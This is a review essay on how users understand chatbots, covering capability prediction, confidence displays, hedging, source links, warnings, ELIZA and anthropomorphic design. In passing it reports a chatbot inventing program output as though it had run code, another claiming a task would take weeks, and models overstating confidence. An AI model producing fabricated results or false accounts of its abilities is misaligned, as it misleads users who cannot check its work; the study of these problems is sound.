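The 2024 survey tested models that are now out of date, and researchers do not appear to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence is indirect. If people judge a model by what they find hard themselves, their guesses should become more accurate as models start to fail at the same things people do.

On some tests of reasoning, the problems that people find hard tend to be hard for models too. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. People got 84.6% right on the problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, and 48.7% on those that at least three-quarters failed. The correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was 0.67, which leaves more than half of the variation between problems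 unexplained. In *SciPredict* (2026), where models had to predict the results of scientific experiments, human experts' ratings of difficulty were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings.

Human difficulty matches model difficulty less well at both ends of the scale. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better where more people succeeded, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong. A user who went by human difficulty would not have given the model those puzzles. At the easy end, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 83% of people found the word "loll" in puzzles where models missed it 98% of the time.

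Outside puzzles and exams, a task's difficulty for people sometimes doesn't predict how well a model will do it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short written answers, found no reliable link between how closely human markers agreed on a question and how well models marked it. A few early successes are also a poor guide to how a model will do on a long task. In the simulations of *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), even leading models had damaged 25% of a document's content on average by the end of a long series of edits. The errors were rare but severe, so a user who checked only a few edits could easily have missed them.

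A model's settings can also change the pattern of its failures. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' failures on ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam with the error rates of the students who sat it. Giving a model more computation per answer changed which questions it got right as well as how many, and the relation between models' failures and students' error rates differed between model families. Experience with a chatbot's quick mode may therefore be a poor guide to its slower one.

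On this evidence, newer models have become somewhat easier to predict on exam-like reasoning problems, and not clearly so in everyday work. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theoretical reason why the surprises persist as models improve. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with answers in between becoming less reliable as the gap gets longer. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average gap they experience is

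0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user likewise meets a model's weak areas more often than its average score suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 metre and 4 metres and makes every crossing safer, but people still walk 80% of the distance over the longer gaps. The bridge is an analogy, and Gans does not fit his model to data, but it shows why a better mental model is useful. A cautious user who cannot tolerate an average of more than 6 metres should stay off the first bridge unless they can see the pylons and cross only the short gaps.

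Researchers can already predict some of the tasks a model will fail. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe, a method that rates each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention or reasoning it demands. ADeLe builds a profile of a model from its results on rated tasks, then uses the profile to predict whether the model will succeed at a new one. A large set of tests can therefore reveal a pattern in a model's uneven abilities that a user could not find from a handful of trials.

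Users can also misjudge how much a chatbot helps with a task it does well. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected help from an AI system to save 68.5 seconds per task on average. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no measurable difference on easy ones. People also predict their own behaviour poorly. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that almost nobody planned to ask an AI system for another word for "enjoy", but as many as 54% did.

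### Requests that the product could not carry out

In all these studies, the chatbot could at least attempt the task. Users also ask for things a product has no means of doing. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with every extra feature off, so it could not open web pages, accept files, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

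The researchers randomly sampled 500 conversations that seemed to be in English and about the programming language Python, then excluded 92 that weren't. In 50 of the remaining 408, about one in eight, at least two researchers agreed that the user might have a misconception. A conversation could have more than one label.

| What the request assumed | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | 20 | A link to a dataset that the program should process |
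| Checks that require running the program | 14 | A request to remove every error |
| Reliable algebra | 7 | A percentage to work out |
| Running code | 4 | "make the code run and check for input 5" |
| Memory of earlier conversations | 4 | A request to redo a previous answer in dollars and cents |
| Output other than text | 3 | A weather chart for the port of Genoa |
| Access to the user's computer | 3 | A question about where a file had downloaded |

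O'Brien and colleagues stress that these are possible misconceptions, because a log does not record what the user believed. Someone may paste a link just to see what happens, or write "remove every error" only as a firm request for care. Many users pasted in the error message when fixing code, which suggests they knew the chatbot could not run the program to produce it. When three other members of the team labelled a sample, their agreement with the original labels was modest (0.43 to 0.50 on a scale where 0.8 counts as strong). Requests for web access were the clearest cases. The counts are weak evidence about wider beliefs, such as how a model uses a very long text, because these rarely show in the wording of a request.

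Many current products can search the web and run code, so some of these requests would now succeed. But whether a user's belief about what a chatbot can do is correct still depends on the product, its settings, the subscription and the date. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's tool for running Python, which the company introduced in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and later switched on by default. The same expectation was wrong for one user and right for another, and it became right for more people though their understanding hadn't changed and the interface looked much the same.

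A chatbot's reply can keep users from noticing that they have asked for something it cannot do. One user asked what a percentage came to, and the chatbot wrote a program for the calculation and then made up a line of output, as if it had run the program. In another conversation, the chatbot wrote a program to process a dataset at a link that it could not open. A calculator without a square-root key makes its limits obvious, but a language model can produce text that looks like the result of almost any action. A refusal would correct the user at once, but O'Brien and colleagues have not yet counted how often WildChat's chatbot refused and how often it responded as if it could do the task. They also recount an anecdote about a chatbot that said a task would take several weeks, and whose user came back weeks later to ask about progress.

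### Telling users what a chatbot can do

Asking a chatbot what it can do is not a reliable way to find out. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though there was a trend towards improvement among Claude models. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam recognised the hardest questions as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other questions were barely related to their results.

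O'Brien and colleagues want the product to display its abilities outside the conversation, with icons or a standard list of specifications beside the text box. Since users tend to assume too much, they argue that a notice of what is missing, such as "no web access", may matter more than a list of what is present. They have not tested either idea. Such notices should work best for yes-or-no facts that the company knows and can keep up to date, but they may also create new errors. One of the researchers met a colleague who knew that a university's chatbot accepted data files and wrongly concluded that, once it had a file, it could not make anything up about the data. An icon for web search could similarly mislead people into assuming that every answer came from a search.

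Reliability is harder to list because it varies from request to request. One option is to show worked examples of successes and failures, but in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, ten diagrams in order of difficulty shifted people's bids by only a few cents. ADeLe suggests forecasting reliability for each request instead. Users who can't check the chatbot's first answers have to judge them by their wording, which adds another source of error to their later inferences.

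The best evidence that an interface can help comes from a change that gave users no information about what the AI could do. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI system, and told them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should handle a final batch of each colour. The best plan was to assign blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI, which would get 72% right on average, compared with 66% for using the AI throughout.

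For half the participants, the AI system had a name and typed out its answers like a person. For the others, it was a plain "black box". In the first group, 34% chose AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% found the best plan, compared with 73%. The black-box group seem to have relied less on what they know about other people and more on the results in front of them. The groups were small, and the difference in finding the best plan was only just statistically significant (p = .046). The task was also easier than real chatbot use, because the colours had already sorted the problems into those the AI system should handle and those it should not. Chatbot users' questions do not come sorted this way.

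## Judging from the wording of an answer whether it is right

Users who can't check a chatbot's answer often judge it by how it is written. The wording can mislead them, because a language model may give an answer a low probability and still explain it in confident prose. Designers have tried to show this uncertainty with percentages, coloured highlighting, general warnings and phrases such as "I'm not sure". These signals can help users catch mistakes only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, the signals reflect that difference, and users check or reject the doubtful answers.

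### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers chose 350 questions for each of the first two models and 336 for GPT-4o mini, spread fairly evenly from low to high model confidence.

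For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it computed for the letters A to D. If these were 0.46, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.09, which add up to 0.92, the model's confidence in A would be 0.46 / 0.92 = 50%. Trivia questions have no fixed list of options, so the researchers showed GPT-4o mini its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Chatbot users do not normally see either number.

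In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers scored these estimates for discrimination and for calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across levels of confidence. The calibration gap is the calibration error of people's estimates minus that of the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the model's discrimination score minus people's.

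| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (percentage points)** | | | |
| Model's confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (0.5 is guessing)** | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
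| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, but only 2 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, at 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. People's confidence in GPT-4o mini's answers was therefore almost as well calibrated as the model's own, but they were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at judging answers about it.

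Some of the calibration error may come from the choice of questions. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, which included a larger share of questions it was unsure of. Someone who correctly expected 85% would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain why people did much worse than the model at picking out its wrong answers to the same questions.

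Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations sound more certain than they should. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may make models write more convincingly. The most probable text to follow a model's answer may also be text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the versions with no reasons had about nine.

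The 179 participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

Most of these people knew little about the subjects, so they had no good way to check the reasoning. A physicist might well spot the flaw in a long explanation of a physics problem. The explanations also came after the answer, whereas some chatbots now show their written reasoning before it.

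### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People rely far more on answers that are worded confidently. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". If a chatbot's wording matched its internal confidence, users might learn which answers to doubt.

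Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect from their second experiment. They had assigned the phrases regardless of the model's confidence, so they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. The calibration gap fell from 16 points to 5 for GPT-3.5 and from 14 to 7 for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, people's estimates became better calibrated than the model's confidence. The discrimination gaps shrank to 0.06 for GPT-3.5 and 0.09 for the other two models.

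These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to calculate the figures. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the results for GPT-3.5 still improved, with a discrimination score of 0.65 and a calibration error of 20 points. Another 81 people gave similar results when they read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure. No participant used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence, so the experiments can't show whether people would learn to trust such a chatbot's hedges more over time.

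Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the answer it gives. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain very briefly why it was unsure of a correct answer to a question about two colliding carts, it gave an irrelevant reason and then named a different option as correct.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know the correct one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer they had rejected was right 39% of the time.

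### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 American crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers collected in July 2023 from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search assistant. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

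| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the AI's answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. How participants interpreted the hedges may partly explain the difference. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limits (21% versus 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

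Since the hedges were random, the improvement must have come from greater caution in general. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge answered only 33% of the questions correctly. The first-person group answered 52% correctly when the AI's wrong answer was hedged and 44% when it was not, so people seem to have become more careful even with answers that sounded sure.

Whether such caution pays off depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right a fraction p of the time, the average change is

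8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

This is positive only if p is below 74%. For impersonal hedges, which led to a loss of 11.7 points on right answers and a gain of 15.2 on wrong ones, the limit is 57%. These limits are rough, because they rest on an exploratory analysis and assume that people would react the same way to an AI that was usually right. But they suggest that random hedging would make users of an accurate chatbot slightly worse off. Hedging mostly on wrong answers would avoid much of that loss.

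Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for designers, cites this experiment in favour of first-person hedges. One of its sample phrases is "I am 60% confident that…", although Kim and colleagues did not test percentages. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

### How informative a model's stated confidence is

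A company that wants to show the model's confidence as a percentage can take it from the model's probabilities, as Steyvers and colleagues did, or ask the model for a number. The probabilities were informative but far from perfect. Their discrimination score was 0.75, which means that, given one right and one wrong answer, even a user who followed the model's confidence exactly would trust the wrong one more about a quarter of the time.

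Asking the model how confident it is tends to give a worse result. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes findings that models overstate their confidence and that no single prompting method fixes this. One study it covers suggests that models imitate how people express certainty in the training text instead of reporting their own uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that the confidence a model reports is more closely related to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

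Further training can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to whether its answer is right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the small model Llama-3-8B at first stated high confidence in its right answers and in many of its wrong ones. After training aimed at matching its stated confidence to its accuracy, it stated low confidence in many of those wrong answers. So a model can contain information about its likely mistakes that it does not express by default.

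### Percentages and highlighted words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays of uncertainty on 192 people with university degrees. The participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, which answered about half of them correctly. They could also open links or search the web. One group saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the argument with a percentage for each step. A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no display of uncertainty.

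None of the displays improved accuracy. People got 65.7% right with no display, 61.7% with the bar, 64.6% with the diagram and 64.8% with the shading, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The displays did change people's behaviour. Shading made them agree with the AI more often, by about six points whether it was right or wrong. The diagram made people check less. They opened links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer and saw less need for outside sources. Both the bar and the diagram made people less confident in their final answers, without improving those answers.

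Poor confidence estimates may explain why the displays failed. The researchers asked the model for the percentages in the bar and the diagram, and deliberately did not select answers with good estimates, because they wanted to reflect current practice. The experiment therefore can't show how people would use an accurate percentage. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't improve their decisions. Among answers with similar scores, people still couldn't tell which were wrong.

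Shading can also mislead users, who are likely to read red as doubt about the fact. The score for each word was one minus the probability the model gave it, and a word can be improbable just because another would do as well. If a model gives "physician" a probability of 60% and "doctor" 38%, "physician" gets an uncertainty score of 40%, although the claim is the same either way.

Other experiments with highlighting had different results. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some saw low-confidence text in orange, and some also saw high-confidence text in green. Highlighting lowered trust in the answers whether it marked high or low confidence. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that highlighting affected people's reliance on GPT-4o less than the two other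 measures they tried, and gave people a worse impression of the advice.

The three experiments measured different things, so their results do not strictly contradict one another. None of them found that highlighting helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though Li and Aral measured only trust and willingness to share. A version with random shading, like the E-meter's random needle, would show whether people were responding to the information or just to the colour.

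### Source links

Unlike confidence displays, links give users a way to check an answer, but only if the sources are real and users open them. Li and Aral gave some people valid links and others broken or invented ones. Both kinds raised trust in the answers by the same amount.

People may treat the presence of a link as evidence that an answer is right. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but they opened a link for about a third. Some may have read only the titles. One participant assumed that an answer was right whenever the title of a link agreed with it.

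Links can still be useful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* summarises another experiment, in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations made people rate a chatbot's statements about data as more accurate. All the statements in that experiment were correct, so any increase in belief counted as an improvement. The invented links in Li and Aral's study show why tests also need false statements.

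### Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is the same for every answer, it can help only if it prompts users to check answers and they are able to do so.

Bo and colleagues tested such a warning on 400 people. Participants first answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw a standing warning to verify the advice, some saw highlighting, and some got advice that left out the direct answer. The researchers could then measure whether people accepted advice that was better than their own answer and rejected advice that was worse.

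The measures generally made people follow bad advice less, but also good advice. Only the warning improved people's choices about when to rely on the advice, and only for the logic questions. This may be because people can check an argument by rereading it, but can only guess again at the number of beans in a jar. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after the right one. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a simple warning reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance.

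*The Transparency Trap* (2026) is more pessimistic, describing disclaimers as ineffective even for educated, technically literate people. Its evidence is weaker because the study relied on 52 people's own ratings in a simulated setting and did not check whether they had noticed the disclaimer.

Many users already know, without a notice, that AI answers can be wrong. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw no uncertainty display often checked the answers anyway, and some said they did so because AI systems had given them wrong information before. This group still gave the same answer as the AI on about half the questions it got wrong.

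## Presenting a chatbot as a machine, a tool or a companion

Users' ideas about what kind of thing a chatbot is may affect what they expect from every reply. Someone who thinks of it as a friend may expect it to care about them, while someone who thinks of it as a machine may watch for faults. Companies encourage one idea or another through names, greetings and chat windows, and journalists and advertisers add their own. These cues may change what people believe about a chatbot without changing what they do, and the first chatbot already raised questions about both effects.

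### How ELIZA produced its replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA in the 1960s. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a shared computer, and the computer typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program looked for words on its list of keywords, found "you", and tried the patterns stored with that word until one fitted. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, split the sentence into four parts:

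| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems that | you | hate | me |

A second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserted the third part into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The rule applied whatever the third part meant, so "It seems that you laminate me" would produce "What makes you think I laminate you".

If a sentence contained no keyword, the program typed a remark such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that their boyfriend made them come here. Much later, the user types only "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had saved the earlier sentence because it contained the word "my", and used it now because "Bullies" was not a keyword, but the reply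 looks like an insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply in the conversation responded only to the line just before it, so readers had invented any other continuity they noticed.

These rules came from a script called DOCTOR, which imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. The setting suited the program because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the reply has a purpose. Weizenbaum argued that speakers protect their sense of being understood by crediting the other side with knowledge and insight that they supplied themselves.

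### What he reported and what others added

The evidence about ELIZA's first users is anecdotal. Its creator, Weizenbaum, wrote in 1966 that it was very hard to convince some people that the program was not human. A year later, he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on it for a long time, asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He made clear that she knew she was talking to a machine.

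Weizenbaum drew stronger conclusions in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote a passage in which he recalls being startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, another version of their article, includes his remark that short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

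The secretary's request is weak evidence of delusion, because people may want privacy while they type about personal matters whether or not they think the machine understands them. Users were also told, before a first conversation, to imagine a problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role throughout. The replies quickly got worse if they dropped the role.

Later retellings changed the story. Spichak (2026), in *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?*, uses the secretary as an example of how ELIZA drew people in, but leaves out that she knew it was a program. In another version, she is outraged when her employer tells her he can read the logs of every conversation, a detail missing from his 1967 account. Natale (2018), in *If software is narrative*, uses ELIZA to show how competing stories about a program can go beyond what the program does.

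Even the common description of ELIZA as a chatbot that played a therapist comes partly from retelling. *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), by the researchers who found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021, counts at least five major versions of the program and describes DOCTOR as one demonstration of a general-purpose system. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that ELIZA's creator never set out to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, ran the original program on an emulated computer of the period, so anyone can now check how it replied, though not how its first users reacted.

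The 1966 paper suggested experiments that would provide more than anecdotes. One was to tell people they were talking to a machine and then find out what the conversation led them to believe about it.

### Three short videos

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied what people heard about language models. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults with no specialist knowledge of AI or computer science to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, had the same narrator, introduction, ending and explanation of how language models learn from data. In the one section that differed, the "machine" video explained how language models produce text, the "tool" video described the tasks they are suited to, and the "companion" video presented them as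 potential social partners with intentions.

Participants then rated language models from 1 to 7 on each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ratings tended to be correlated.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
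| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like language models are (separate question) | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, while the machine and tool videos had no clear effect on them. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so the group was not simply repeating what it had heard. Some people may still have given the answers they thought the video called for. Because the survey came straight after the video, it can't show how long the beliefs lasted.

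The emotional ratings were low in every group. The companion video seems to have made people a little less certain that language models have no feelings, without persuading most people that the models have them.

Watching any of the videos raised people's average confidence in their ratings of mental capacities from 4.47 to 4.95 out of 7. The experiment can't show whether this confidence was justified, because many of the capacities have no agreed correct rating. A language model can certainly do computations, but whether it holds beliefs or has intentions depends partly on what those words mean, and philosophers disagree about that.

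People who attributed more of a mind to language models did not necessarily trust them more. The companion group rated its trust in the models' answers at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for the tool group. The tool and machine groups also felt more able to get a language model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video (5.39 and 5.15, compared with 4.70).

### Whether the beliefs changed behaviour

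In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. For each question, they read a reply from "Theta", a fictional system whose answers GPT-4o had written in advance. Half of the replies were wrong, and half of both the right and the wrong replies contradicted themselves. For example, one reply stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later that diving there is completely banned.

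The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities by about as much as before, but it had no clear effect on reliance. Participants in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, with no statistically significant differences between groups. They were no less likely to agree with Theta when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), and this difference was not statistically significant either.

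The machine video did affect how people responded to contradictions. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85% when Theta's reply was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself. In the machine group, it fell from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay alert. But half of the contradictory replies in this experiment gave the right answer, so a contradiction didn't indicate whether the answer was correct. The machine group's greater caution would be more useful if contradictory answers are usually wrong in everyday use.

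Using the system also weakened some of the beliefs. A random half of the participants rated the mental capacities after answering the questions. In the companion group, they rated cognitive capacities 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 among people who had not yet seen Theta's replies. Ratings were similarly lower in the tool group, but there was no clear drop across all four groups together. Half of the replies contradicted themselves, so a better system might not have had this effect.

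On this evidence, a short message can change what people believe about language models while barely changing how often they accept factual answers. However, the questions were low-stakes, and participants could not talk to Theta. Believing that a chatbot has feelings might have more effect on whether someone confides in it, takes its relationship advice or feels guilty about closing the chat window, none of which the experiment tested.

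### What people believe without a video

In an exploratory study, researchers had 16 people try two customer-service chatbots, recorded the on-screen conversations and interviewed the participants. Without prompting from the researchers, the participants drew on two kinds of mental model, one human-oriented and one technology-oriented, to understand the chatbots and predict what they would do. The sample is too small to show how common each kind is.

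The researchers worried that a human-like design would lead customers to treat a chatbot like a member of staff, when the software could not handle that level of conversation. This risk depends on the system, since talking to the software as if to a friend worked well in Hoefer's calendar trial.

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 American adults and found that 67% thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. The more often people used it, the more experience they attributed to it. Using a chatbot may encourage this belief, but people who already lean towards it may also use chatbots more.

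The 67% figure includes people who thought consciousness was only a remote possibility, so it is compatible with the low ratings for emotion in the video experiments. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) cites a survey of 2,040 people which found that people judge minds on two main dimensions, agency (the ability to act) and experience (the ability to sense and feel). Participants in the video experiments rated reasoning and knowledge fairly high and feelings very low. A headline about how many people think a chatbot "has a mind" can hide this difference.

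The two video experiments also give a rough idea of change over time. Between November 2024 and August 2025, average ratings for the cognitive capacities in both surveys fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while those for emotional capacities hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. The samples were not fully comparable, however, because the researchers screened the first by self-reported knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used language models. Still, the results give no sign that people attributed more emotion to language models as the systems became more capable.

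### The dispute over human-like design

Human-like interfaces mislead users, according to So and colleagues. They say a good metaphor makes differences as visible as similarities, but chat interfaces mostly show how a chatbot resembles a person. Users take turns with a chatbot in a window like the one they use to text friends. Blinking dots make computation look like thought, and in January 2026 ChatGPT greeted users with "Where should we begin?" Claude's opening screen at the time used its smallest type for the notice that Claude was an AI and could make mistakes.

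They also link taking the metaphor literally to reports of delusion and suicide, and cite research in which lonely people were more likely to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Such reports can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the model's replies or the person's earlier condition. The psychiatrist John Torous told Spichak that there is no definitive evidence that talking to language models causes psychosis in people who did not have it before.

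The case for treating a chatbot as if it had beliefs and aims goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work also inspired the three videos. Dennett described three ways to explain and predict a complex system. The physical stance starts from the system's mechanism, the design stance from its purpose, and the intentional stance from the beliefs and goals that would make its behaviour reasonable. For example, people taking the intentional stance expect a bird to fly away because it knows a cat is coming and is afraid. Such predictions are usually right, and they require no knowledge of the bird's brain.

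The intentional stance suits language models because nobody can work out a model's reply by hand from billions of weights. A user who assumes that a chatbot knows French and wants to help will correctly predict that it will translate a menu. This assumption is a functional mental model expressed in psychological language. It can be accurate about behaviour even if the chatbot doesn't know or want anything in the way a person does.

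So the disagreement is partly about which predictions matter. Assuming human-like abilities works badly when a system's strengths and weaknesses don't follow a human pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants, for example, divided up the work less well when the AI system seemed like a person than when it was a plain black box. The programming user who came back weeks later to ask about progress also made an assumption that would be sensible with a human colleague but was false for a chatbot. Expecting a system to act like a person seems to help people phrase requests, but it is a poor guide to what they can trust the system to do alone.

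The video experiments can't show whether interfaces should have human-like cues, because every participant in the second experiment saw the same Theta. To isolate the effect of the cues, researchers would have to vary the name, greeting or animation while keeping the answers the same.

### Metaphors that emphasise the differences

So and colleagues propose interfaces that would make users more aware of how language models differ from people. Some of their ideas replace human cues with reminders of the physical system. A chatbot might appear as a fire, with figures for its energy use, or as a data centre that shows how it is analysing the user. They also sketch animations that would replace the blinking dots shown before a reply and illustrate part of what the model does.

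Other ideas exaggerate the human cues until they become uncomfortable. Eyecam, an existing webcam set in artificial flesh, moves and blinks like a living eye, which makes it hard for people to forget they are being watched. For a chatbot, the researchers imagine an office employee who claps loudly after each user message. They mean the clapping to expose both the surveillance and the insincerity of a system that praises whatever people type.

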